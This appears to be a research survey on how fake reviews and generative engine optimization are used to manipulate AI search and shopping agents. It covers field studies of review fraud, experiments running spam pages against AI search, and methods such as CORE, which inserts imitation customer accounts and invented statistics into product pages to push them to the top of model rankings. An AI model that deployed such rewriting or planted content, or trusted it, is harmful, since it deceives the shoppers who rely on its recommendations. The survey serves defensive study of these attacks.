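The agency could afford to write the pages whether text was expensive or cheap. Cheap text matters more to the kettle maker, who can now cover the cost of 70 articles with a modest number of recommendations. Language models may therefore spread manipulation from a few lucrative markets to ordinary products, where each page used to earn too little to justify its cost.

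When text is this cheap to write, the largest cost is likely to be placing it on a site. Renting a section of a newspaper's site can be expensive, but posting a comment on a public forum is free. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* found in simulations that adding as few as 13 words to one page could get a product into an agent's report.

Conversion and expected loss are the least certain terms in the sum. Measuring conversion would require matching an assistant's recommendations with later purchases, but the AI company holds the recommendation records and the seller usually holds the purchase records. Estimating the loss would require knowing how often AI companies catch misleading pages and what they then do to the publisher. Storm's figures can't stand in for either, since asking for advice is very different from receiving an unwanted email about pills.

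### Can payment pressure work against ordinary goods?

Payment pressure worked against counterfeit software because the sales broke the card networks' rules and the brand owner could prove it. Selling a kettle under its maker's own name doesn't break the networks' rules against counterfeits or unlawful drug sales, even if every review of it is false.

It is also unclear who could complain. Under the system McCoy and colleagues studied, only the brand owner had standing to do so, and sellers soon exploited this. Two programs that sold counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products, continued to sell counterfeits of other brands, and kept their accounts. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent, hoping to avoid trademark complaints. Levchenko and colleagues had already noted that herbal products were a harder case because they were largely unregulated.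 Ordinary goods such as kettles are harder still, and they made up most of what was sold by one GEO network that researchers have since observed.

Ordinary sellers don't depend on a handful of banks, either, because many banks will serve a legal shop, usually at a low fee. A bank may drop a seller with too many disputed payments, but few customers will dispute a payment because a working kettle is louder than a review promised.

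Card networks could forbid deceptive promotion as well as illegal products. Banks would then have to decide whether reviews were false and whether the seller had arranged them. Sellers could abuse such a rule to hurt competitors, as people did with Google's Penguin update by aiming bad links at rivals' sites. A company could publish fake praise for a rival's kettle and then report the rival to its bank. Losing the ability to take cards would hurt an honest shop far more than losing some search traffic.

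The money that pays for the promotion is a more promising target. The sites that Moore and colleagues studied depended on advertising networks, which can stop paying a site without showing that anyone broke the law. That matters because it is an open question whether such sites are criminal or merely a nuisance, according to Moore's summary in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Fashion crimes* (2011). Retailers that pay commissions to review sites could likewise refuse to pay for fabricated tests.

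Cutting off payments to spam pages has two limits. Search companies run some of the largest advertising networks, so they may earn money from the pages they ought to cut off. Moore and colleagues were encouraged to find fewer advertising sites among the results for expensive search terms, where the incentive to tolerate them should be strongest. This approach also can't stop a company like First Page Sage from praising itself on its own site, because there is no commission to withhold.

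The tracing method in *Click Trajectories* may carry over better than the penalty. Test purchases showed that shops with different names, including eight brands of replica goods, belonged to the same business. Payment records could likewise show which review sites belong together. If six sites that recommend a kettle all collect their commissions through one account, an AI agent should treat them as one source. Operators could hide the connection by opening several accounts, but each account would have to pass the payer's checks, so it would be harder to create than another website.

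## Field studies of fake reviews

Payment records show what spammers earn, but they rarely show whether false content changed anyone's judgment. The best older evidence on that concerns reviews, because a review is testimony. The reviewer claims to have stayed in the hotel or used the kettle, and a reader who hasn't must decide whether to believe it. An AI agent faces much the same decision when it finds a product durability test on an unfamiliar site.

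Fake reviews are hard to study because they imitate honest ones. A furious or ecstatic review is weak evidence of fraud, since people with extreme experiences are also more likely to write reviews. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which a site's rules or a company's decision happens to divide similar businesses into groups, much as a researcher would in a trial.

### What an extra star is worth

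In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca of Harvard Business School measured how ratings on Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, affect restaurants' revenue. He matched the ratings of Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009 with revenue figures from the state's tax authority. Good restaurants would earn more even without Yelp, so to isolate the effect of the displayed rating, he used the fact that Yelp rounds each average to the nearest half-star. A restaurant that averages 3.24 shows three stars and one that averages 3.26 shows three and a half, although their customers liked them almost equally. If revenue jumps at that threshold, the displayed rating is the likely cause.

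Luca found that one more star on Yelp raised restaurant revenue by 5 to 9%, with the gain going to independent restaurants. Ratings made no difference to chains, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS study finds positive Yelp.com reviews lead to increased business*, presumably because diners already know what a chain serves.

A restaurant can have a financial incentive to post even one fake review. Suppose it has 20 reviews that average 3.2 stars. A fake five-star review raises the average to 3.29, which rounds to a displayed rating of 3.5 stars instead of 3. By Luca's estimate, that extra half-star raises revenue by 2.5 to 4.5%, or $25,000 to $45,000 a year for a restaurant that takes in $1 million.

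Luca's study could be undermined if many owners just below a threshold bought a review to cross it, because the restaurants on either side would then differ in more than their displayed stars. Mother Jones' *Good Reviews are Good for Business* raised another doubt, that revenue in Luca's regression seems to fall as ratings rise, except at the jump itself. This odd pattern makes the exact percentage less trustworthy. Luca also measured the effect of ratings in general, so the study shows why someone would fake a review but not whether anyone did.

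### An open site and a closed one

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for fake reviews by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. In October 2011 the researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized American cities from both sites.

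Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap between a hotel's TripAdvisor and Expedia ratings was different for hotels with more reason to cheat. Comparing the two sites' ratings directly would have been misleading. TripAdvisor was easier to cheat, but the average hotel had 3.52 stars there and 3.95 on Expedia, perhaps because TripAdvisor attracted harsher reviewers.

Their theory is that owners have less reason to fake reviews when they have more to lose from being caught. A fake review helps one hotel, but a scandal can hurt every hotel with the same owner. Archon Hospitality, a company in their data, owned 41 hotels, so it had much more to lose from a single fake than the owner of one independent hotel. In one case, after an executive at an Irish hotel solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

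The estimates below are changes in the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia, in percentage points. A neighbour is another hotel within half a kilometre.

| Circumstance | Share of one- and two-star reviews | Share of five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has a neighbour | +3.0 | no clear effect |
| A neighbour is independent | a further +1.7 | no clear effect |
| A neighbour's owner has several hotels | −2.5 | no clear effect |
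| The hotel itself is independent | no clear effect | +2.4 |
| The hotel's own owner has several hotels | no clear effect | −3.1 |

The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. It would have about six more fake negative reviews if it stood next to an independent hotel with a small owner than if it had no hotel nearby. An independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

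The evidence for attacks on neighbours is stronger than the evidence for self-praise. The self-praise effects may reflect a difference in taste, with TripAdvisor's users liking small independent hotels more than Expedia's users did. When Mayzlin and colleagues accounted for features such as a hotel's age and class, the two self-praise effects shrank by roughly half, so features they could not measure might explain some of the rest. A difference in taste is a much less plausible explanation for the neighbour effects, because guests seldom know who owns the hotel next door. The neighbour effects also held up better in the checks, though some were smaller when the researchers replaced Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site.

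The method can't show how common fakes were overall. If every hotel on TripAdvisor had ten, the comparison would miss them all.

### Which restaurants cheat

Yelp filters out reviews that its software flags as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the filtered reviews as fakes and examined which restaurants had them. The filter had caught about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants were more likely to have favourable fakes when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less likely when they belonged to a chain. When competition increased, restaurants became more likely to receive unfavourable fakes, which fits the pattern among neighbouring hotels.

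Luca and Zervas found the same main patterns in a second set of data, on businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews. This is good evidence that the patterns don't just come from Yelp's filter, which would make little-known restaurants appear to cheat if it distrusted their reviews. However, a sting finds only owners careless enough to deal with strangers.

### Watching sellers buy reviews

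In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed Amazon sellers arranging fake reviews. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

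Sellers posted a picture of a product and, in private messages, gave reviewers words to search for on Amazon instead of a direct link, which Amazon might have noticed. Reviewers bought the product at full price, waited about ten days, and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. Sellers then refunded them through PayPal and, for about 15% of products, also paid a commission, on average $6.24. Because the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review "Verified Purchase".

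From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers. After recruitment began, the average new rating each week rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the products' higher positions in Amazon's search results lasted longer.

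Sellers also tended to cut prices and buy advertising during these campaigns, so the reviews might not deserve the credit. An accident helped to separate the causes. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, and the sellers of 74 products had the bad luck to start recruiting in the weeks around that purge. Their review counts barely grew. He and colleagues compared these products with the 1,307 whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon's sales rank gives the best-selling product the number 1, so a lower number is better. The unlucky products' numbers rose by about 22%, while the others' fell by about 16%. (The 2021 version of the paper gives the difference between the groups as 45.5%, but its own regression estimate works out at 31%.)

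This is the best causal evidence in the four studies, but 74 products is a small group. The purge also coincided with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. The analysis controls for anything that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for shifts in demand for particular products, such as a surge for thermometers or a collapse for luggage. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false purge date four weeks earlier or later, which is reassuring.

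He and colleagues conclude that buying reviews is profitable, but this is less certain. Products got five or six more reviews a week but only about four more sales, and some of those sales were the refunded purchases. The two averages may not describe the same products, since the researchers estimated most unit sales from rank. The benefits may also have lasted beyond the weeks they counted. Many sellers kept paying for reviews, which suggests that they at least believed it worked.

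### Did buyers end up with worse products?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews can be harmless or even useful. A good new product has no reputation, and its maker has more to gain from early attention than the maker of a bad one, because satisfied customers will later leave real praise. On this view, fake reviews work like advertising, and buyers should remain happy after the fake reviews stop.

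In a shorter account, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He and colleagues report that the weekly average rating fell from 4.4 stars when recruitment stopped to 4.1 eight weeks later, as one-star reviews became more common. Sales also declined. The theory should have worked best for very new products, but it did worst there. Two months after recruitment ended, more than 20% of ratings were one-star for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it began.

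Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, because some customers may give a mediocre product one star to pull down a score they consider inflated. Still, these customers bought something worse than the rating had led them to expect.

The Amazon sellers complicate the finding that businesses cheat when their reputation is weak. Their products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting, slightly better than competing products, and only 14% had fewer than four stars. Earlier campaigns may have inflated those scores. But almost none of the sellers had a well-known brand, and their sales had been falling for weeks before they began recruiting. So a high rating is poor evidence that a seller has no need to cheat. The lack of an established name is a better warning sign, and it appears in all three studies of cheating.

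### What a purchase requirement does

A review tied to a purchase is what economists call a "costly signal", meaning that it is easy to send honestly and hard to fake. An honest guest has already paid for the room and needs only a few minutes to write the review, whereas a faker has to arrange a booking first. On TripAdvisor, a faker needed only an email address, and freelancers on Fiverr offered to write hotel reviews for $5.

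For a seller on Amazon who refunds the reviewer, He and colleagues give the cost of one fake as:

cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

The seller gets most of the price back from Amazon, so the main expense is usually the product itself. For a $25 kettle that costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon charges 8%, tax and fees come to about 17.5% of the price, and a fake review costs the seller about $19.40. Each additional honest sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the kettle costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40, an honest sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1 sales. At a given price, then, the requirement burdens sellers of shoddier products less.

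The purchase requirement does more to prevent attacks on competitors. To post a fake complaint about a rival's $25 kettle, a seller would have to refund the reviewer about $27.40 and get nothing back from Amazon, while the rival would gain a sale. The seller would also share the benefit with all the other kettle makers. He and colleagues therefore thought fake negative reviews unlikely in this market, although both earlier studies had found signs of them on sites that did not require a purchase. On the open web, a false article about a rival's kettle costs no more than a flattering one about the writer's own, so AI agents should expect both.

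Expedia's rule probably had a similar asymmetry. A hotel with empty rooms could have booked one in an employee's name for little more than Expedia's commission, although the card payment would have left a trace. If some hotels did this, the comparison with TripAdvisor understates how often hotels posted fake praise of themselves.

A purchase requirement also limits volume. A thousand fake reviews of the $15 kettle would cost about $19,400, while a thousand free accounts take only time to open. This is the kind of cost per identity that is needed under the theory of fake identities. But a purchase doesn't prove that the reviewer is honest. A seller can pay a genuine customer for a review by refunding the purchase, and Amazon's label looks the same whether or not the customer got a refund.

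### Deletion after the campaign is over

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited paid reviewers. It seems to have chosen fairly well. Of the deleted reviews, 98% came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those that stayed. The deleted reviews were also longer and had more photographs, so someone who trusted those signs would have kept the wrong ones. Yelp's filter, by contrast, was less likely to catch long reviews. The researchers knew which products had sellers who bought reviews, but they could not check each deletion, so it is uncertain how many honest reviews Amazon removed.

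The larger problem was that Amazon deleted reviews too slowly. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, and the average for more than 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had already had weeks of better ratings and higher sales. Search positions hardly worsened in the two months after recruitment ended. He and colleagues took this as a sign that Amazon was not demoting the sellers it caught, and suggested that it could do so.

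The March purge shows that faster deletion can make buying fake reviews a waste of money. Sellers who recruited reviewers just before or during the purge paid for products and refunds but got almost no increase in reviews, much as someone who buys links gains nothing if Google ignores them. Deletion only has this effect if it happens before the fake reviews lead to sales.

### The law so far

Buying fake reviews was already risky under general laws against deception. In 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift paid $300,000 to settle claims in New York over fake reviews of itself. The United States and Britain have since adopted specific bans.

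The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued its rule in August 2024. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* lists what it prohibits, including fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders or relatives, and payment for reviews that express a particular opinion. The last of these describes the Facebook trade. The rule also covers company-controlled review websites, such as a site of "independent" kettle tests that a kettle maker secretly runs. This provision may matter more for AI agents.

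The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a fake review brings a seller $10 in profit, about a 1 in 5,300 chance of paying that penalty would wipe out the gain. But there has been little enforcement. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). The conduct in the letters included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), but the letters were not findings of guilt. By then, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, which DLA Piper (2025) describes as mainly about false claims of earnings. The researchers also found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the Amazon products, and 84% of these sellers were in China, where an American penalty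 is hard to collect.

Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect on April 6, 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It applies to people who write, commission or publish them. Review sites have a reason to act before a regulator asks, because a business that publishes customer reviews now has a duty to prevent fakes and can be liable for ones it did not know about (Cripps, *Fake reviews*, 2026).

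The Competition and Markets Authority checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that 90% of them made changes, though this does not show that fake reviews declined. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026) reports that the authority opened its first formal cases on March 27, 2026, and can fine firms up to 10% of global turnover. One case concerns whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked its staff to write favourable reviews of its crematoria. Another, described in BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*, concerns whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. When it opened the cases, the authority had not concluded that anyone had broken the law.

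These companies have offices and reputations in the country that regulates them, so laws like these will probably do more to restrain them than to restrain a seller who can close one account and open another.

### Reviews that an AI can write

A language model can write a convincing review in seconds, but this matters less on Amazon than on a site that asks only for an email address. None of the $19.40 spent on the fake Amazon review pays for writing, and a seller who uses a model still has to find a customer with a purchase history and give away a kettle. On the more open site, most of the work is writing the review, and a model can do nearly all of that.

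Models also weaken detection methods that rely on wording. In 2011 computer scientists paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that honest reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. Mayzlin and colleagues pointed out that the hired writers had never visited the hotels, and that an employee would know where the lift was. A model that has read the hotel's website and its real reviews could supply many of the same details.

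American law will probably put most of the responsibility on the businesses that use these tools. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the FTC issued an order finding that an AI company was not responsible for deceptive reviews, although the company had earlier settled with the agency.

### What an outside agent cannot see

Amazon can link a review to an order, and the reviewer's account to their other reviews. These links were essential to the March purge, in which deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers. A shopping assistant run by Amazon could use the same records. An agent that reads the open web usually sees only the text and perhaps a "verified purchase" label, which any site can print beside any review. If a kettle blog says its staff bought and tested twelve models, the agent has no order records to check.

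An AI shopping agent could try to copy the hotel study by comparing a product's ratings on sites with and without a purchase requirement, but this would rarely work for one product. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically move the gap in negative reviews by about seven percentage points, and the largest neighbour effect was less than five. Mayzlin and colleagues could detect that effect because they had data on thousands of hotels. A company that runs an AI agent could also compare ratings across many products and learn which sites or kinds of seller to distrust, but the agent could not learn this from the dozen pages it reads for one shopper.

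An agent can use the findings about motive without access to order records. It can often tell when a product has no established brand and many close substitutes, and can then look for stronger evidence before recommending it. This would put honest newcomers at some disadvantage, as does any rule that is stricter with new names.

Deleting fake reviews does not correct ratings already quoted elsewhere. If a blogger writes that a kettle has 4.5 stars on Amazon while its seller is recruiting fake reviewers, the article will still give that rating after Amazon deletes the reviews behind it. An agent that reads the article without checking the current rating will repeat the inflated one.

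## Experiments that try search-spam and rewriting techniques on AI search

Search spam and fake reviews show what people will do for a better ranking, but not whether the same tricks work on a system that rewrites the question, runs its own searches and then writes an answer. Some researchers have tested this by running old spam pages against AI search, and others by rewriting ordinary pages to see whether AI systems then cite or recommend them more.

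### Old spam against nine AI search systems

Chen and colleagues mapped the steps that ten AI search products share and tested nine of the products against spam that had already worked on Google. They searched Google for 11,800 terms, some related to illegal content and others taken from trending topics, and saved the top 50 results for each. They used trained classifiers to find 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam page. They kept 1,000 of these pairs, 200 for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection, and "semantic confusion", which hides a promotion in legitimate text copied from elsewhere.

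They gave each term to each system three times, for a total of 27,000 requests, and counted an attempt as blocked if the answer did not cite the spam page. By their calculation, the systems blocked 99.78% of attempts. At the average rates they report, about 157 of every 1,000 attempts ended before the system ran a search. Another 828 failed because the search did not return the spam page, 13 failed because the system retrieved the page but left it out of the answer, and about two succeeded.

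ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages, while Komo, a small commercial service, cited them in about 1.6% of all attempts and about 4.5% of those that used semantic confusion. Keyword stuffing worked on none of the nine systems.

### Why so little spam got through

Most of this protection was incidental. ChatGPT stopped 75.8% of attempts by not searching. In about three in ten of these cases it refused for safety reasons, and in the rest it mistook the search term for a statement and replied from its own knowledge. Neither behavior would protect someone who asks a clear, harmless question, such as one about kettles.

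Query rewriting also hindered the spammers, because their pages were tuned to particular phrases. When Chen and colleagues entered the systems' rewritten queries into Google, about 98% did not bring up the original spam page. Even queries that differed from the original by only a few characters brought it up less than 10% of the time. That rate is so low that something else may have contributed, since Google's results change over time and it may have removed some of the pages. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the original query still brought up the page, so they may overstate the effect of rewriting.

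Several open-source systems searched through services such as Tavily, so a page that ranked on Google had to rank there too to reach them. Most of the nine systems favoured well-known domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference keeps out a spammer's new site but, like TrustRank, gives the spammer a reason to post on a well-known site or break into one.

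A system can get a perfect score for blocking spam and still give unreliable links. Perplexica, an open-source program, retrieved none of the spam pages, but more than 60% of its links were unreliable because it made up web addresses.

Newer versions of ChatGPT still rewrite queries and find pages that Google does not. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data ChatGPT sent to the browser while it answered 80 questions, each asked 20 times. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT did not search for the user's exact words in any of the 1,600 runs. On average, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Google's first five pages of results and OpenAI's search tool for developers together returned only about a quarter of the pages ChatGPT cited. A spammer who reaches the top of Google for one phrase therefore can't assume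 ChatGPT will retrieve the page.

### What the 99.78% leaves out

The choice of test pages favoured the AI systems because Chen and colleagues started with spam pages that had got past Google. Any system whose results differ from Google's will do well on such a test. If they had started with 1,000 spam pages that Perplexity cited, Google might have looked just as resilient. They also counted a page as a success on Google if it appeared anywhere in the top 50 results. A system that reads only ten results would miss many of these pages even if it used Google's own ranking.

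Of the 1,000 pairs, 600 came from searches related to illegal content, which developers train their models to avoid. In a separate check, before writing their answers, the systems dropped about three-quarters of the illicit links they had retrieved. A false kettle review would not set off that kind of filter. The models were also early ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

The study is good evidence that crude spam built for Google's ranking does not automatically work on AI search. It provides much less evidence about pages written with AI search in mind.

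### Test sites built for AI search

Chen and colleagues also built 450 websites, each promoting a different invented brand of the same kind of product. The sites were in nine groups of 50. One group had plain pages, one used semantic confusion, and each of the other seven used a technique meant to suit AI search, such as shorter paragraphs, more images or wording that anticipated the system's rewritten queries. Every site carried a notice that it was a test, and the researchers took them down afterwards.

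The published percentages show how the successful sites were divided among the nine groups, not how often each technique succeeded. If the techniques made no difference, each group would have about 11%. On GPT Researcher, an open-source system, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 59% of the test sites in final answers, but that share could come from thousands of recommended test sites or a few dozen. Some of the totals were probably tiny. Perplexity's shares in final answers are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that they may rest on as few as eight recommendations.

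Shorter paragraphs and anticipated queries did best on most systems, but on Storm, another open-source system, pages with shorter paragraphs did worse than plain ones. ChatGPT and Gemini did not open any of the test sites. The researchers had told the systems to search only within the researchers' own domain, so the test sites competed only with one another. The experiment can therefore suggest which techniques work better than others, but not whether any would beat an honest page on the open web.

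### Where GEO began

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023), which they presented at a conference in 2024. They gave GPT-3.5 a question and the text of Google's top five results, and asked it for an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the new answer with the old one.

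Their main measure of visibility was the share of the answer's words that came from a page, with earlier sentences counting for more. Before rewriting, the chosen page averaged 19.3%. These were the results for some of the methods:

| Change to the page | Visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% |
| Add citations | 24.6% |
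| Stuff with keywords | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and the main source of the often-repeated claim that GEO can increase visibility by "up to 40%". In a survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) points out that people often present this number as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment could not show that, because the page was always among the five that the model received. Aggarwal and colleagues also found gains on Perplexity, a commercial system, but they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

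Some of the gains may have come from false information. In one example, the rewriting model inserted a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots into an article about automation, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The method did not require such numbers to be true. The early evidence for GEO is therefore partly evidence about misleading content, although the paper presents its techniques as legitimate.

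When all five pages added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues hoped this effect would help small publishers compete with large companies, but it would also help a low-quality page with invented citations.

### When several competitors rewrite

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *C-SEO Bench* and found much weaker effects. They used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books) and questions about news, debates and general topics. They measured how many places a document moved up in the model's citation order.

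Of 54 combinations of a technique and a subject area, three brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best technique, which put a summary for the model at the top of the page, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. It raised 26% of them, lowered 13% and left 61% in place. Adding statistics lowered documents on debate questions by 0.8 places.

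The order of the documents in the model's input mattered far more. Moving a retail product to the top, without changing its text, raised it by 2.77 places. A company that wants an AI recommendation may therefore gain more from ordinary search optimization than from rewriting its pages for a language model.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, since a model can write more about a page without mentioning it any earlier. Puerto and colleagues argue that the original paper's position-adjusted scores support their finding, but this is not convincing because those scores rose by almost as much as the unadjusted ones. The results may also differ because the studies used models a generation apart or chose different questions.

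Puerto and colleagues then increased the share of competing documents that used the same technique from 10% to 100%. The average gain shrank steadily and ended near zero. The endpoint was to be expected, because ten products cannot all move up the same list, but the decline shows that early adopters gained at their competitors' expense and lost the advantage as others copied them. Game-theoretic models of competing publishers predict the same pressure to keep up.

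### Rewritten pages on the live web

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer models with a benchmark called LIVE-GEO. They invented 80 brands of obscure products and published six versions of each brand's product on a public website. One version had the original text, and each of the other five had text rewritten by a different GEO method. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers gave the page addresses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked each system to rank the six versions. They also gave the text directly to five language models without web access.

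One method, CORE, did far better than the rest. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it adds text to a product's description and revises that text according to how a model ranks the product. Some of the added text imitates a customer's account of buying the product and comparing it with others. Jin and colleagues tested CORE on the last of ten products in Amazon's search results, which the models were very unlikely to recommend. In these tests, the best version of CORE led the models to rank that product first in 80.3% of cases.

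By chance alone, each version in LIVE-GEO would come first for about 17% of brands. The actual shares were:

| System | CORE version first | Original first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok | 67.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek, text only | 82.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 57.5% | 1.3% |
| Kimi, text only | 56.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, text only | 23.8% | 7.5% |
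| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 2.6% | 44.9% |

Claude reversed the ranking and put the CORE version last on average. This is surprising because Claude 4 had been the most easily influenced of the four models Jin and colleagues tested. Kong and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it suggests that a technique's success against one version of a model is a poor guide to its success against the next.

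CORE had a large lead over the other systems, but the test suited it. Three of the researchers had also developed CORE, and they used ChatGPT's rankings to improve CORE's pages before the final test. They did not report doing this with Gemini or Grok, so the results for those two are better evidence that the method transfers. The product names also included the name of the rewriting method. When the researchers replaced these labels with neutral ones, CORE's share on ChatGPT fell from 83.8% to 76.3% in a comparison at equal prices.

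The order of the links mattered too. On ChatGPT, CORE came first for 73.8% of brands with one fixed order and 93.8% with the reverse. On Gemini, at equal prices, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in the two fixed orders. If order were the only cause, the result for random order would probably be near the other two. Gemini may have behaved differently from one run to the next, but the researchers repeated an identical test only on ChatGPT.

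A more basic limitation is that the six products differed only in their text and, very slightly, in price, so the models had little else to base a choice on. Real kettles differ in noise, durability and price, so persuasive wording would probably matter less, unless it included false claims about those qualities.

Some of the descriptions contained false claims. Kong and colleagues used a program to compare the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. The program flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, including one that claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention". It flagged only one of CORE's descriptions, but it did not check the reviews, which CORE had also rewritten. The products have never had customers, so none of the reviews describes a real customer's experience.

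### Getting into the answer from the open web

LIVE-GEO's pages were on the live web, but the AI systems did not have to find them among millions of others. When ChatGPT received only the brand's page and had to open the products from there, CORE's share fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. In ordinary use, a page also has to reach the model in the first place:

chance of citation = chance of retrieval × chance of citation once retrieved

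An experiment with a fixed set of documents sets the chance of retrieval to 100%, so it can measure only the last term. A rewrite that makes a page more persuasive can still reduce its citations if it also makes the page harder to find.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, measured both effects. They built a search system over 171,003 web pages, in which one program retrieved pages by matching words, another re-ranked them and GPT-5 mini wrote the answer. They rewrote one page for each query and ran the search again. On average, rewriting the main text lowered the share of these pages that appeared in the top 20 search results from 58% to 53%, and the share that the answer cited from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence", which few people would type into a search box.

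The design exaggerates the harm somewhat because Kim and colleagues chose only pages that were already among the ten the model received, so a rewritten page could drop out of that group but could not enter it. The relative loss at retrieval also depended on the search program. It was about 9% with word matching, 2% with matching by meaning, and 5% with a program that combined the two.

Rewriting can also help with retrieval. When Kim and colleagues changed only titles, headings and other descriptive fields, the share of pages in the top 20 rose to 71%, but citations rose only to 52%. A method that treated each stage separately raised citations to 58%. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports a larger gain for a rewriting program called AgentGEO. In one test with word-matching search, the share of target pages that reached the model rose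 from 51.7% to 67.4%, and the model cited 89.4% of the pages it received, up from 85.2%. The share of all target pages that were cited rose from 43.6% to 59.8%, mostly because more of them were retrieved.

These are still laboratory search engines, without the link data, spam filters and site reputations that Google uses. Martinez surveyed work up to July 2026 and found no technique that had a lasting effect across several platforms on whether AI systems find a page.

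It can be easy to get AI search to retrieve a page when nobody else has written about its subject. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and published posts about it on ordinary platforms. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search platforms had cited the posts. The test is weak evidence about searches for subjects like the best electric kettle, where thousands of pages compete. But it suggests that AI search, like the ordinary search that Moore and colleagues studied, is easiest to manipulate on obscure subjects.

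## Experiments with fabricated authority, false agreement and planted comments

Most of the rewriting experiments changed how a page described a product. A manipulator can also fabricate evidence, for example by inventing an institute that recommends the product or by adding a comment to a forum thread that AI systems already read. In experiments, such fabrications almost never misled some models but often misled others.

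### What early models found convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to find real pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and asked it to answer the question. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

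Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral had little effect on its win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Among unedited passages, those that resembled the question more closely won more often on every model except GPT-4.

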